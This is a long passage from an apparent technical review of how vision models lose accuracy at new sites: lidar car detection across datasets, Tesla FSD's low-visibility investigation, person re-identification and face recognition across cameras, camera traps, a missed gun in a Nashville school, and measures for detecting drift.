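Wang and colleagues checked this in the other direction by testing all the detectors on KITTI with looser IoU thresholds. At thresholds below about 0.4, the detectors trained on other datasets did about as well as the one trained on KITTI, which showed that they had located the cars but drawn inaccurate boxes. Cars in KITTI are smaller than in the other datasets, and each detector tended to predict the sizes it had learned. Lidar reaches only the near sides of a car, so the detector has to estimate where the far side is from the cars in its training data.

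Wang and colleagues tested how much of the loss came from car size by giving each detected car its true dimensions without moving or turning the box. This raised the KITTI-trained detector's score on Waymo from 11.9 to 77.1, closing 89% of the gap to a detector trained on Waymo. For a Waymo-trained detector tested on KITTI, the same correction closed 94% of the gap.

This correction uses the true size of every car, which is unknown on the road. The practical version needs only the average car size in the new place, which can come from sources such as vehicle registrations or sales figures. Wang and colleagues resized the cars in the original training scenes, both the boxes and the lidar points inside them, to match the new average, then trained the detector further on the altered scenes. They also tried training it further on ten labelled scenes from the new place.

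| From | To | Unchanged | Average size corrected | Ten local scenes | Trained locally |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | Waymo | 11.9 | 53.3 | 70.9 | 85.3 |
| KITTI | Argoverse | 27.7 | 48.2 | 49.2 | 57.8 |
| KITTI | nuScenes | 13.3 | 23.9 | 21.7 | 38.1 |
| Waymo | KITTI | 13.1 | 48.7 | 67.0 | 82.5 |
| Argoverse | KITTI | 33.9 | 46.1 | 49.7 | 82.5 |
| nuScenes | KITTI | 13.4 | 35.6 | 58.7 | 82.5 |

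The average-size correction recovered 41.4 points when a detector trained on KITTI was tested on Waymo, or 56% of the gap to the local detector. It recovered between 25% and 68% of the gap across the six rows. Wang and colleagues call car size the single dominant factor. The experiment with true sizes supports that for Waymo, but even true sizes recovered only about half of the gap when a detector trained on Argoverse was tested on KITTI. Argoverse was recorded in Miami and Pittsburgh, with a different lidar arrangement.

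Adding the average difference in car size to the predicted boxes, with no further training, worked much less well. The KITTI detector then scored 86.1 on Waymo when its boxes were evaluated from above, but only 16.2 when they were evaluated in three dimensions. The detector had already adjusted its boxes a little to the bigger cars, and Wang and colleagues think the fixed addition overcorrected them.

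Labelling ten scenes takes little work compared with building a new training set, and using them worked better than the size correction in five of the six rows. A company entering a new country could do both. These detectors date from 2020 and used only lidar points, so the figures don't apply to a current system that also uses cameras. But the mechanism would affect any model that has to estimate the hidden side of a lorry.

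### Lidar layout and camera mounting

Wang and colleagues' datasets also differ in their sensors. nuScenes, recorded in Boston and Singapore, used one lidar with 32 beams, while KITTI used one with 64. If the beams are evenly spaced, they are about 0.9° apart in nuScenes and 0.45° apart in KITTI. At 50 m, the lines of points are then 76 cm apart in nuScenes and 39 cm apart in KITTI, so a car 1.5 m high gets about two lines in nuScenes and four in KITTI. Waymo's five lidars together return about ten times as many points per car as the single lidar in nuScenes.

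A sparser sensor gives the detector less data, even if it was trained on that sensor. Comparing transfer in both directions between Waymo and nuScenes, again for nearby unobstructed cars, illustrates this.

| From | To | Score at home | Score at new site | Drop | Due to harder data | Due to shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | nuScenes | 85.3 | 21.6 | 63.7 | 47.2 | 16.5 |
| nuScenes | Waymo | 38.1 | 36.7 | 1.4 | −47.2 | 48.6 |

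The nuScenes detector's score fell by only 1.4 points when it moved to Waymo, because Waymo's richer lidar offset almost all of the loss from the shift. That loss was 48.6 points, measured against the 85.3 that a detector trained on Waymo scores there. The Waymo detector's score falls far more when it moves to nuScenes, but it loses less to the shift, measured against a detector trained on nuScenes. A better lidar would improve its score more than retraining would.

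Wang and colleagues conclude that sensor quality matters more in testing than in training. Their comparison can't isolate the lidar's effect, because the cities, car sizes and weather changed too. To isolate it, researchers could record one drive with two sensor layouts, or compare the same recordings with and without some of the lidar beams.

For a camera, geometry predicts part of the error. Put a level camera at height $H$ above a flat road, with focal length $f$ measured in pixels. The tyres of a car at distance $Z$ appear $y$ pixels below the horizon, and if the car has width $W$, it looks $w$ pixels wide:

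$$y = \frac{fH}{Z}, \qquad w = \frac{fW}{Z}.$$

A network can learn to judge distance from either cue, but it also learns the $f$, $H$ and typical $W$ of its training data. Suppose a manufacturer moves a camera from a saloon to a van, raising it from 1.5 m to 2.0 m above the road. The position of the tyres now suggests that a car 40 m away is 30 m away, while its width still suggests 40 m. If the manufacturer instead keeps the camera at 1.5 m but fits a wider lens, reducing $f$ from 1,000 to 800 pixels, both cues put the car at 50 m. Overestimates like this are the dangerous errors, because the system would brake too late.

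A known change of lens is easy to correct by rescaling the image to the old focal length, though this narrows the view or loses detail. A change of camera height is harder to correct because a higher camera shows the tops of some objects and what lies behind others, which rescaling the old view cannot reproduce. Real networks combine many cues, so these figures indicate the direction and a plausible size of the error, which still has to be measured on the new vehicle.

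### Tesla's system in glare, fog and dust

Public roads are the final test, but measurements there are much poorer. The most relevant case is Full Self-Driving (FSD), Tesla's driver-assistance system, which a driver must supervise at all times. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, began investigating FSD in October 2024 over crashes in reduced visibility. On 18 March 2026, NHTSA began a more thorough stage of the investigation, called an engineering analysis (*Opening Resume ODI Report Identification Numbers*, 2026). According to Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*, the analysis covers 3,203,754 vehicles and is often the last stage before a recall.

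Just Auto's *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe* counts nine incidents and six more that may be related. The nine include one fatal crash and two with injuries. In the crashes it reviewed, NHTSA found that FSD either did not detect common conditions that impaired its cameras, such as glare and airborne dust, or did not warn the driver until immediately before the crash. NHTSA also found that FSD "lost track of or never detected a lead vehicle in its path", as quoted by Jalopnik.

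That last finding, a lead vehicle missing from the system's own record, points to a perception failure. Most crash reports show only that a car hit something, which could also result from a wrong prediction of its movement or a bad decision about braking. The finding doesn't establish a performance drop of the kind measured in the tests above, because there are no matching figures for how often FSD loses a lead vehicle in clear air or how many miles Teslas drove in glare without crashing.

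It also doesn't establish deployment shift, because Tesla's training data may well contain plenty of glare. On ACDC, training on the right conditions recovered most of the lost performance, so the images contained the information but the network trained on Cityscapes couldn't use it. But if low sun saturates the sensor, the image no longer shows the car ahead, and further training can't recover it. The car then needs another sensor, or it has to detect the problem and slow down or hand over control in time.

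Tesla began moving from cameras with radar to cameras alone in mid-2021, according to Just Auto, and introduced software to detect degraded vision as part of that change. The investigation is largely about this software. ACDC gives some idea of why detecting degraded vision is hard. Sakaridis and colleagues scored networks with a measure that rewards low confidence on unreadable pixels and penalizes it on readable ones. DeepLabv3+ scored 67.8% with its own confidence estimates, lower than the 70.0% it scored by claiming full confidence everywhere. With a perfect map of the unreadable regions, it scored 73.3%. Tesla's software may work quite differently, but a network's ordinary confidence is evidently a poor substitute for a dedicated check.

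Tesla started updating its check for poor visibility on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash of November 2023 to NHTSA, according to a passage from the regulator in The Truth About Cars' *NHTSA Escalates Investigation into Tesla’s Full Self-Driving-Related Crashes*. Tesla's analysis found that the update might have affected three of the nine incidents. NHTSA didn't know which cars had the update when it opened its engineering analysis. It will examine the update's coverage and ability to detect poor visibility, among other things (NHTSA, 2026).

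The count of nine may be too low. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its internal data and labelling prevented it from identifying crashes uniformly, and the agency believes this could have led to under-reporting.

The investigation has since turned to what Tesla knew. In *Information Request ID EA26002-01*, NHTSA asks Tesla about its design strategies, testing and timelines. 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), a Chinese report based on an article by the American site Electrek, reports 24 requests and a deadline of 12 August 2026. One request concerns an internal Tesla document whose title translates roughly as "Radar saves us". Another concerns a 2024 change that turned the alert for degraded vision from red to yellow and removed its sound. If that change contributed to a crash, the warning would be at fault, even if the software had detected the glare.

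Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* described the engineering analysis as still under way after a crash in mid-October 2026. An open engineering analysis means that the regulator has found enough to keep investigating but has not concluded that there is a defect.

### Recalls and crashes with other causes

Several better-known cases are weaker evidence about vision than their headlines suggest. Tesla recalled about 2 million cars with Autopilot, its older driver-assistance system, after an investigation of crashes that included collisions with parked emergency vehicles. NHTSA closed that investigation after concluding that Autopilot's controls and warnings were insufficient for a system that needs constant supervision. The recall addressed drivers who stopped paying attention and did not settle whether the cameras had trouble with flashing lights and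 stationary fire engines.

In a separate FSD investigation, NHTSA is examining traffic violations, mostly at junctions, including how cars respond to signals. A car that runs a red light may have misread the light, or may have read it correctly and misjudged what to do, and the reports would look the same in both cases.

Robotaxis would be a cleaner test because they have no supervising driver whose inattention could be blamed. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026), dated 9 October, opens a review of a petition about an estimated 1,000 Tesla robotaxis that allegedly exceed the speed limit in active school zones. The petitioner supplied three links to videos, and the file lists no crashes. The petition doesn't link the alleged speeding to poor visibility or an unfamiliar place, so it adds nothing to the evidence on deployment shift. A model trained elsewhere could plausibly mishandle a limit that applies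 only at certain hours, but the cause could equally be an outdated map or a planner that fails to act on a correctly detected sign.

A single collision can reveal little about its cause. In October, a Tesla in Fairfield, California, drove through cones and flares into a closed section of motorway and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring two officers. The driver reportedly said he had been asleep with FSD on. Digital Trends notes that investigators had not confirmed that FSD was active or established that any visual limitation played a part. It is easy to assume that a gap in the training data was to blame, because the crash happened at midnight on an unusual road layout, a scene that a training set might lack.

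The car's logs could settle much of this. An engineer could check whether the patrol car was on the system's list of detected objects before the impact. If it was, the failure came later, in planning or control. If it wasn't, the engineer could run the recorded camera images through the model again with the glare or darkness reduced, and see whether it detected the car. The public rarely gets such detailed data. In November 2026, Hill and Parkinson reported three more fatal US crashes in which one of the two systems was reportedly on (*Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, 2026), and the federal records of those crashes are redacted.

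## Surveillance: drops across cameras, scenes and backgrounds

A model trained on footage from one fixed security camera may face little shift on that camera beyond nightfall, weather and the seasons. The shift is larger when the model runs on other cameras, as it usually does for buyers, who rarely have labelled footage of their own.

### Matching people across camera networks

A guard at a railway station may want to know where else a man in a grey coat appeared that day. A detector cuts every passer-by out of the footage, and a model converts each cut-out into an embedding. The software then sorts these cut-outs, called the gallery, by how close their embeddings are to the man's. The model trains on pictures of the same people from several cameras and learns to place pictures of one person close together. Even in-domain tests use only people who were not in the training data, so a test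 on another camera network adds only new cameras, new places and perhaps a different kind of crowd.

In *Person Transfer GAN to Bridge Domain Gap for Person Re-Identification*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2017) introduced MSMT17, a dataset of 126,441 pictures of 4,101 people. The pictures came from 15 cameras on a campus, filmed in the morning, at noon and in the afternoon on four days with different weather. They trained GoogLeNet, a standard network of the time, on MSMT17 and on three older datasets, and tested each version on MSMT17.

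| Trained on | Rank-1 on MSMT17 | mAP on MSMT17 |
|---|---|---|
| MSMT17 | 47.6 | 23.0 |
| DukeMTMC | 7.1 | 1.9 |
| Market-1501 | 3.4 | 1.0 |
| CUHK03 | 2.8 | 0.7 |

MSMT17 is also harder than Market-1501. Wei and colleagues cite earlier work in which GoogLeNet reached 51.7% mAP when trained and tested on Market-1501. About 29 of the 50.7 points between that score and 1.0% come from the harder dataset, and about 22 come from the shift.

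Rank-1 accuracy also depends on the size of the gallery. The MSMT17 gallery has 82,161 pictures of 3,060 people, so a random guess would be right about 0.03% of the time, and 3.4% is about 100 times that. Wei and colleagues also trained a network on CUHK03 and tested it on PRID, a small dataset from two street cameras. With only 200 people in the gallery, its Rank-1 accuracy was 2.0%, compared with 0.5% for guessing.

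Much of the failure on PRID came from differences in image style. Wei and colleagues trained a generative network, using unlabeled PRID pictures, to restyle the CUHK03 pictures to look like those from PRID's cameras. The network changed the light and background but kept the person. Training on pictures restyled for one of the two cameras raised Rank-1 accuracy to about 18%, and training on both sets raised it to 37.5%. The second set doubled the amount of training data, but it also provided examples of each person in both cameras' styles, which are needed to learn to match people between those cameras. Restyling the Market-1501 pictures to look like MSMT17, with one style for all 15 cameras, raised Rank-1 accuracy on MSMT17 only from 3.4% to 10.2%.

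Duke University has since withdrawn DukeMTMC, a dataset of footage from eight cameras on its campus, but researchers still report scores on it. *AIDA-ReID* (2026), for example, includes it among its benchmarks and describes the use as strictly academic.

### Cross-network scores in 2025 and 2026

Current models do much better on unfamiliar camera networks, but the drops are still large. In *DiffReID*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a model built on CLIP, which was pretrained on captioned pictures from the internet. They also trained the model on each of the datasets it was tested on, so their mAP scores can be used to separate the part of a drop caused by the shift from the part caused by a harder site.

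| Trained on | Tested on | Score at home | Score at new network | Drop | Due to harder data | Due to shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market-1501 | MSMT17 | 91.5 | 24.6 | 66.9 | 12.5 | 54.4 |
| MSMT17 | Market-1501 | 79.0 | 54.2 | 24.8 | −12.5 | 37.3 |
| Market-1501 | DukeMTMC | 91.5 | 51.9 | 39.6 | 5.9 | 33.7 |
| MSMT17 | DukeMTMC | 79.0 | 60.3 | 18.7 | −6.6 | 25.3 |

The newer model loses 54 points of mAP in the shift from Market-1501 to MSMT17, more than twice GoogLeNet's 22. It is not less robust, however, because it keeps 31% of the mAP that training on the target dataset would have given it, while GoogLeNet kept 4%. GoogLeNet lost fewer points because its mAP was lower even when it was trained on the target dataset.

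The model trained on MSMT17 loses less performance when tested on DukeMTMC than the one trained on Market-1501. MSMT17 has more cameras, more varied lighting and more people than Market-1501, and any of these could explain the smaller drop.

Performance looks better when measured by rank-1 accuracy. The model trained on MSMT17 ranked the right person first for 82.5% of queries on Market-1501, although its mAP was 54.2%. It usually found one easy match and ranked the person's other images much lower. That may be enough for a guard who wants a single sighting, but not for one reconstructing a whole route. Every query in these tests also has a correct match in the gallery. At a real station, the person may have left, and the software will still rank somebody else first.

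A separate comparison by a company researcher supports the cross-network figures. *Person Re-ID in 2025* (Balasubramanian, 2026) tested CLIP-ReID, another model built on CLIP and trained on MSMT17. The model's mAP was 50.6% on Market-1501 and 58.3% on DukeMTMC, both within a point of the figures that Wang, Zhang and colleagues list for it. Its mAP was 38.6% on GRID, a set of low-resolution pictures from an underground station, and 7.9% on photographs of celebrities, whose clothes probably vary between pictures.

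Balasubramanian lists MSMT17 as the training set for OSNet, a small network that scored 83.6% on Market-1501 and 3.4% on MSMT17. Those scores make sense only if OSNet was trained on Market-1501 instead.

General pretraining isn't enough for matching people without training on that task. SigLIP2, a large model trained on captioned pictures but not on matching people, scored at most 9.1% on Market-1501, DukeMTMC and MSMT17. All three datasets come from university campuses, so a shopping centre or an airport could be further from the training data than the three datasets are from each other.

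An operator can also adapt a model with unlabelled footage from its own cameras. *Confidence-Guided Pseudo-Label Refinement for Unsupervised Cross-Domain Person Re-Identification* (2026) follows a procedure in which the model first learns from labelled pictures from one camera network. The model then assigns provisional identities, called pseudo-labels, to pictures from the new network and trains on those. Developers usually get pseudo-labels by grouping similar pictures and treating each group as one person. The table compares such an adapted model with models that had no data from the new network and models trained on its labels. Each score is among the highest in two comparisons, one by Wang, Zhang and colleagues and the other in *MDA framework* (2026).

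| What the model had from the new network | mAP on Market-1501 | mAP on MSMT17 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, trained on one other network | 54.5 | 24.6 |
| Nothing, trained on several other networks | 65.2 | 26.8 |
| Unlabelled pictures | 82.7 | 32.1 |
| Labelled pictures | 92.6 | 79.0 |

Adapting to unlabelled pictures closed about three-quarters of the gap on Market-1501 but only about a seventh on MSMT17. These fractions are rough because the rows come from different methods, and the adapted models may have used weaker networks than the others. Software that a vendor says "adapts to your site" could produce either result. Grouping by similarity works only if the model already tends to put pictures of one person together, and a model with an mAP of 25% often doesn't.

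### Pictures that group by camera

When a re-identification model fails, it often matches pictures of different people because they came from the same camera. Song, Park and Lee (2025) measured this in *Exploring the Camera Bias of Person Re-identification* by grouping pictures by their embeddings and checking how well the groups matched the camera labels. Their score runs from 0 (no relation) to 100. Even perfect grouping by person would score above 0 on most datasets, such as 6.4 on Market-1501, because different people walk past different cameras.

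TransReID, a model trained on MSMT17, scored 4.4 above the perfect value on new people from MSMT17 and 7.2 above it on Market-1501. Song and colleagues conclude that camera bias grows under shift, but in their table SOLIDER, the strongest model they tested, was closer to the perfect value on Market-1501 (0.9 above) than on MSMT17 (2.1 above).

Their experiments with a correction are more convincing. Darkening a set of pictures moved their embeddings in roughly the same direction, whoever was in them, and so did a change of camera. If a camera adds roughly the same offset to every embedding $f_i$, subtracting the camera's average should remove it. With $m_c$ and $\sigma_c$ as the mean and standard deviation of the embeddings from camera $c$, the correction is

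$$\hat{f}_i = \frac{f_i - m_c}{\sigma_c}.$$

The correction needs no retraining or identity labels, only a record of which camera took each picture. It raised the mAP of a model trained on MSMT17 from 68.3% to 76.2% on a selection of Market-1501 pictures labelled by body angle. Correcting separately for each combination of camera and body angle raised it to 80.5%. Supervised models gained nothing from the correction on the camera network they were trained on, which is consistent with the offsets coming from unfamiliar cameras.

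The correction assumes that each camera records a similar mix of people. If one camera covers a staff entrance where everyone wears a blue uniform, its average embedding reflects the uniform, and subtracting that average removes information about people's appearance along with the camera's offset.

### Faces at a gate and in a crowd

A person at an electronic passport gate stands still, faces the camera and can try again. In surveillance footage, the face may be small, turned away, blurred or lit from above, and the person doesn't know their face is being compared.

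The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests face-recognition algorithms on several kinds of photograph. Its report *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019) examines how their errors differ between demographic groups. According to a passage from the report's summary, reproduced by Explore AI Ethics (2019), police take mugshots with a standardized set-up designed to give good images of people of all races, while photographs taken at border crossings fall short of the quality standards. With the border photographs, the algorithms more often failed to match two pictures of the same person if that person was born in Africa or the Caribbean, especially if they were older. The pattern was different for mugshots, and the report relates the difference to image quality.

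The comparison is evidence that worse photographs change an algorithm's errors, but it doesn't give an error rate for surveillance, because a border photograph is much closer to a mugshot than to a frame from a street camera.

At a gate, a second attempt corrects many errors. If the system wrongly rejects 4% of attempts and failures are independent, only 0.16% of travellers fail twice, although someone whose face is badly exposed in the first image will probably fail again. A street camera may capture several frames of a passer-by, but these help less because they share the same angle and light.

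Searching a crowd also multiplies the chances of a false match. If police compare 20,000 passers-by a day with a watchlist of 1,000 people, they make 20 million comparisons, and a false match rate of one in a million would produce 20 false alerts a day. A stricter threshold would reduce false alerts but miss more true matches, especially on cameras whose images already produce low scores.

### One matcher behind eleven cameras

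When the camera changes, the people in the pictures usually change too. *Demographic Effects in Facial Recognition and Their Dependence on Image Acquisition* (Cook, Howard and colleagues, 2019) avoided this problem by using data from a 2018 US Department of Homeland Security trial in which the same volunteers used 11 commercial systems. Sirotin (2021), one of the researchers, explains in presentation slides that they ran the pictures from all 11 systems through a single matching algorithm. Differences in its scores between systems therefore came from how the systems took the pictures, much as rescanning one tissue slide isolates the effect of the scanner.

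The algorithm gave higher similarity scores to two pictures of the same person when the face appeared lighter. The strength of this relationship depended on the camera system, and lightness predicted the score better than race did. Men also scored higher than women when the two pictures were taken on different days, but not when they were taken on the same day. Something that changes between days, such as hair or make-up, may explain this gap better than the camera does.

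A performance gap between demographic groups is different from a performance drop between cameras, but the same experiment can show both. These invented figures are rates at which a system fails to match two pictures of the same person.

| | Lighter faces | Darker faces | Gap between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good camera | 1% | 2% | 1 point |
| Poor camera | 3% | 9% | 6 points |
| Increase from good to poor camera | 2 points | 7 points | |

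In this case, replacing the poor camera would remove most of the gap between groups without any change to the algorithm. A buyer who tested only on the good camera would underestimate both problems. An average over all visitors would hide the gap, and if few visitors had dark skin, it would also hide most of the camera's effect.

The best-known figures on bias in face analysis come from a study in which one program made errors on 0.8% of lighter-skinned men and 34.7% of darker-skinned women. *Exploring Causes of Demographic Variations In Face Recognition Accuracy* (2023) points out that the program labeled single faces as male or female, and that press coverage generally failed to distinguish this from face recognition, which is deciding whether two pictures show the same person. The figures also don't measure a drop in performance across cameras.

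Cook et al. (2025) argue that testing the full system, including its cameras, screens and signs, reveals failures that testing the matching algorithm alone misses, such as a camera that never captures a usable image of a face. The rejected photographs in the Thai eye clinics were the same kind of failure.

### Animals at unfamiliar camera traps

The best-controlled evidence on fixed cameras and their backgrounds comes from wildlife monitoring. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) used 57,868 images from 20 camera traps in the American Southwest, with the animals sorted into 15 classes. They trained on images taken on even days at ten locations, used one more location for validation and tested on the remaining nine. All the locations were in the same region, so the unseen ones had the same kinds of animals and plants. For the in-domain test, they used images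 taken on odd days at the ten training locations.

| Input to the classifier | Error at seen locations | Error at unseen locations | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole picture | 19.1% | 41.0% | 22.0 points |
| Animal cropped out by hand | 8.1% | 19.6% | 11.4 points |
| Whole picture, best frame of a burst | 17.7% | 34.5% | 16.8 points |

Cropping removes most of the background, and it halved the increase in error. This is consistent with the classifier having learned to use the background, but doesn't prove it, because cropping also enlarges the animal and removes the need to locate it. Even on cropped animals, the error more than doubled at unseen locations, so differences in light, viewpoint and camera must matter too. For example, some traps used infrared at night and others used a white flash. The background-swapping tests in the next section better separate the effect of the background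 from these other factors.

Beery and colleagues had no model trained at the nine unseen locations, so they couldn't tell whether those locations were harder. But they chose the locations at random, and the overall mix of species was similar, so a large difference in difficulty is unlikely.

More data from the same locations did little to close the gap. Using all the pictures from each training location, instead of a quarter of them, raised accuracy on cropped animals at unseen locations by less than 3 points. Going from two training locations to ten also made little difference. Beery and colleagues expected the gap to narrow with many more locations. It may, but a model trained on the 243 cameras of iWildCam still lost 16 points of macro F1 at new ones. Generic augmentations in the classifier's training (random crops, mirror images and colour changes) didn't prevent the drop either.

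Animal detection transferred to new locations much better than species identification did. A Faster R-CNN detector, which didn't need to tell a bobcat from a cat, had a mean average precision of 77.1% at seen locations and 70.2% at unseen ones. When Beery and colleagues counted only the most confident detection in each burst, the figures were 84.8% and 84.1%, as an animal that is hard to see in one frame is often clear in the next.

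In *Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review*, Beery, Morris and Yang (2019) warn that accuracy sometimes falls "catastrophically" in a new region, because the model encounters species it has never seen as well as new backgrounds. They propose keeping a general animal detector and training only the classifier on a small set of local labels. The problem is still open, and *WildIng* (2026) tests a new method for it on pictures from the Serengeti and the same traps in the American Southwest.

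Wildlife cameras are only a stand-in for security cameras. Both kinds record thousands of pictures with one background, so a classifier can learn the background in either case. Beery and colleagues name security cameras in new buildings as a case where this matters. But a security camera records continuous video, which makes it easier to separate a moving person from the wall behind, and people aren't camouflaged like a bobcat in scrub, so the error rates from wildlife cameras don't carry over. It seems reasonable to guess that detecting a person will lose less accuracy in a new building than recognising what the person is holding.

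Even a fixed camera's data shifts over time. Beery and colleagues assigned alternate days to training and testing because splitting the data at a single date made the task harder, as the vegetation and the mix of species changed with the seasons. A model trained on summer footage of a car park could have a similar problem in winter.

### Crowd counts and unusual events

A crowd-counting model estimates how many people are in each part of the image and adds up the estimates. To do this, it has to learn how large a person looks, which depends on the camera's height and distance. If a new camera is twice as far from the crowd, each person covers a quarter of the area in the image. A model that relied only on the area covered by people would count a crowd of 200 as 50. Real models also recognise the shapes of heads, so the error should be smaller. Counting a few frames by hand would show whether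 the new camera's totals are too low.

Anomaly detection faces a more basic difficulty, concept shift, because the correct label for the same movement changes with the place. The model learns what normally happens in front of a camera and flags the rest, but a bicycle is unusual in a corridor and ordinary on a street. A model trained only on the first scene can't infer what is normal in the second, so it needs some footage from each new camera, even if it is insensitive to backgrounds.

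### A missed gun in a Nashville school

Schools in the United States have begun buying software that looks for guns in footage from their existing cameras. On 22 January 2025, a 17-year-old shot two fellow students at Antioch High School in Nashville, killing one of them, and then killed himself. The school's gun-detection software, made by Omnilert, did not raise an alarm for his gun.

The district and the vendor both confirmed this but gave different reasons. District officials said the shooter was too far from the cameras, according to Musa's CNN report, *This AI technology was supposed to detect guns in school*. A spokesman attributed the failure to the shooter's "position and location relative to our cameras". Omnilert's chief executive said the gun wasn't visible, and told Gizmodo that this was not a case of the software failing to recognise a firearm. Fox Business' *Omnilert CEO talks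 AI and school safety* says the incident took place outside the system's field of view.

If no camera captured the gun, the model had nothing to detect, and neither better training nor a better model would have helped. The cause was then the placement of the cameras, or the limits of using cameras at all. If a camera captured the gun from far away, the cause is less clear. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a 15 cm handgun covers 30 pixels at 5 m and about 8 pixels at 20 m, by the camera geometry formula in the section on driving. Eight pixels may be too few for anyone to recognise a gun. Deployment shift would be the cause only if eight pixels were enough for a model trained on distant guns but too few for one trained on close ones. Neither the district nor Omnilert has said that deployment shift was the cause.

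Omnilert points out that the same camera raised an alert when police officers drew their guns after the shooting, according to WPLN, Nashville's public radio station. The alert shows that the software was running and could detect some guns from that camera, but not that it would have detected a student's handgun, which may have been further away, partly covered or in view for a shorter time.

A student who survived the shooting has sued Omnilert. According to AI Directory, the student alleges that the company knew, or should have known, that detection depends on the camera's position and angle, its distance from the weapon and the lighting. Most of these allegations concern what a camera can see at all. WPLN reports that Omnilert blames the district's choice of which cameras to connect, and that the district has since connected more cameras and added a second detection system.

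The recorded footage could settle much of the dispute. People who don't know what the software reported could mark every frame in which they can see a gun. If they found none, the miss would not be evidence of a shift. Otherwise, an engineer could test the model on guns of the same apparent size in footage from the cameras Omnilert trained on. A high detection rate on that footage would suggest that the miss in Nashville involved a shift.

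These systems also raise false alarms. Chad Marlow of the American Civil Liberties Union told CNN that false alarms are common and that systems of this type have mistaken broomsticks for rifles and rulers for knives, but he gave no rate. Even a very low rate can produce false alarms every day because the software examines so many frames. A district that checks one frame a second on 1,000 cameras for eight hours examines 28.8 million frames a day, and one false alarm per ten million frames would mean about three a day. A new building with unfamiliar objects and light could raise that number even if the software stayed the same. Omnilert sends each detection to a person for checking, so the harm from a false alarm also depends on that person.

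### How little testing is public

Musa reports that Marlow and Marc Zimmerman, a firearm-injury researcher at the University of Michigan, both said no data show that gun-detection software prevents school shootings. Prevention is hard to measure because shootings are rare. A simpler figure would be the share of visible guns that the software detects on a school's own cameras. The accounts of the Antioch case don't include that figure, even though the district was paying about $1 million for the system.

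NIST tests vendors' face recognition algorithms on large sets of photographs, and the Department of Homeland Security's trial tested whole commercial systems on volunteers. Neither is a test of a camera network that a city or shop already operates. The re-identification scores, by contrast, come mostly from research models on public datasets, so they provide little evidence of how a particular vendor's product performs.

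A vendor's claims can't replace missing evidence. After the shooting, the Nashville district began installing walk-through scanners from Evolv. The company had already settled a lawsuit in which the US Federal Trade Commission accused it of making false claims, including that its scanners detect all weapons.

A school could run its own test when the building is empty, after informing the police. Someone would carry a replica gun past each camera at several distances and times of day and record which passes raised an alert. Twenty passes per camera would be enough to expose a camera that misses half of them, but not to show that a camera is reliable. Even if the software detected the replica every time, it could still miss up to 14% of guns under the same conditions.

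## Detecting a drop at a new site and finding its cause

Researchers needed labels from the new site to measure every drop described so far. A hospital that installs a model has images and outputs on the first day, but biopsy results and follow-up scans can take months, and a shop may never label its footage. Without labels, both can still check whether the new images differ from the old ones and whether the model's outputs have changed.

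### Distance between old and new images

Monitoring tools usually compare sets of images by their embeddings rather than their pixels, because a small change in position alters nearly every pixel. A hospital, for example, keeps the embeddings of a reference set from a place or period in which the model worked well, and measures how far the new embeddings lie from them.

*Transport distance*, also known as Wasserstein distance, is the shortest average distance that the points of one set must move to match the other set. *Maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD) compares how similar images are within each set with how similar they are across the two. *Mahalanobis distance* takes account of how much the reference embeddings normally vary. If their mean is $\mu$ and their covariance $\Sigma$, a new embedding $z$ lies at a distance of

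$$D(z) = \sqrt{(z-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu)}.$$

A move of 2 units counts as 0.5 standard deviations in a direction where the reference embeddings have a standard deviation of 4, and as 20 in a direction where it is 0.1.

Another option is to train a classifier to tell new images from old ones, as Zech and colleagues did with images from different hospitals. A higher AUC means the two sets are easier to tell apart.

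Guan and Zhou (2026), in *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model*, tried all four measures on the Camelyon17 tumour patches. Their model, PathGen-CLIP, was trained on 1.6 million captioned pathology images, none from Camelyon17. It places images and sentences in the same embedding space, and classifies a patch by whether it is closer to a sentence describing a tumour patch or to one describing a normal patch.

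A raw distance is hard to interpret without knowing the ordinary variation, so Guan and Zhou drew 20 batches of 5,000 patches from the three reference hospitals and measured each batch's distance from the full reference set. They then measured the same distance for batches from the fourth and fifth hospitals and divided it by the average for the reference batches.

| | Fourth hospital | Fifth hospital |
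|---|---|---|
| MMD and transport distance | About 25 times the baseline | About 25 times the baseline |
| Mahalanobis distance | About 130 times | About 270 times |
| Change in the model's AUC | −0.23 to −0.25 | +0.03 to +0.06 |

A simple classifier could also easily tell both hospitals' patches from the reference patches. Every measure would have flagged both hospitals, but performance dropped only at the fourth, even though the fifth was twice as far from the reference patches by Mahalanobis distance. The networks that Koh and colleagues trained for WILDS scored much lower at the fifth hospital than at the fourth, so no ranking of the two hospitals by their images alone could correctly predict where both models would do worse.

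The way PathGen-CLIP computes its answer helps to explain this. With two sentences to choose from, its output for a patch with embedding $z$ is

$$p(\text{tumour}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha\, z^\top (t_{\text{tumour}} - t_{\text{normal}})}},$$

where $t_{\text{tumour}}$ and $t_{\text{normal}}$ are the embeddings of the sentences and $\alpha$ is a fixed scale. An embedding has 512 dimensions, but only its position along one direction, from the "normal" sentence to the "tumour" sentence, affects the answer. The distances count movement in every direction. A new scanner can therefore move the embeddings a long way without changing the output. At the fourth hospital, tumour and healthy patches moved closer together along the direction that counts.

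The choice of reference set may matter too. Guan and Zhou measured distance from three hospitals' slides rather than from PathGen-CLIP's training images, because a buyer rarely has access to those images. The fifth hospital's slides could be far from the reference slides but close to some of the training images.

### Changes in the model's confidence

The other signal comes from the model's outputs. Guan and Zhou define a confidence index, which for $n$ patches with tumour probabilities $p_i$ is

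$$C = \frac{2}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} |p_i - 0.5|.$$

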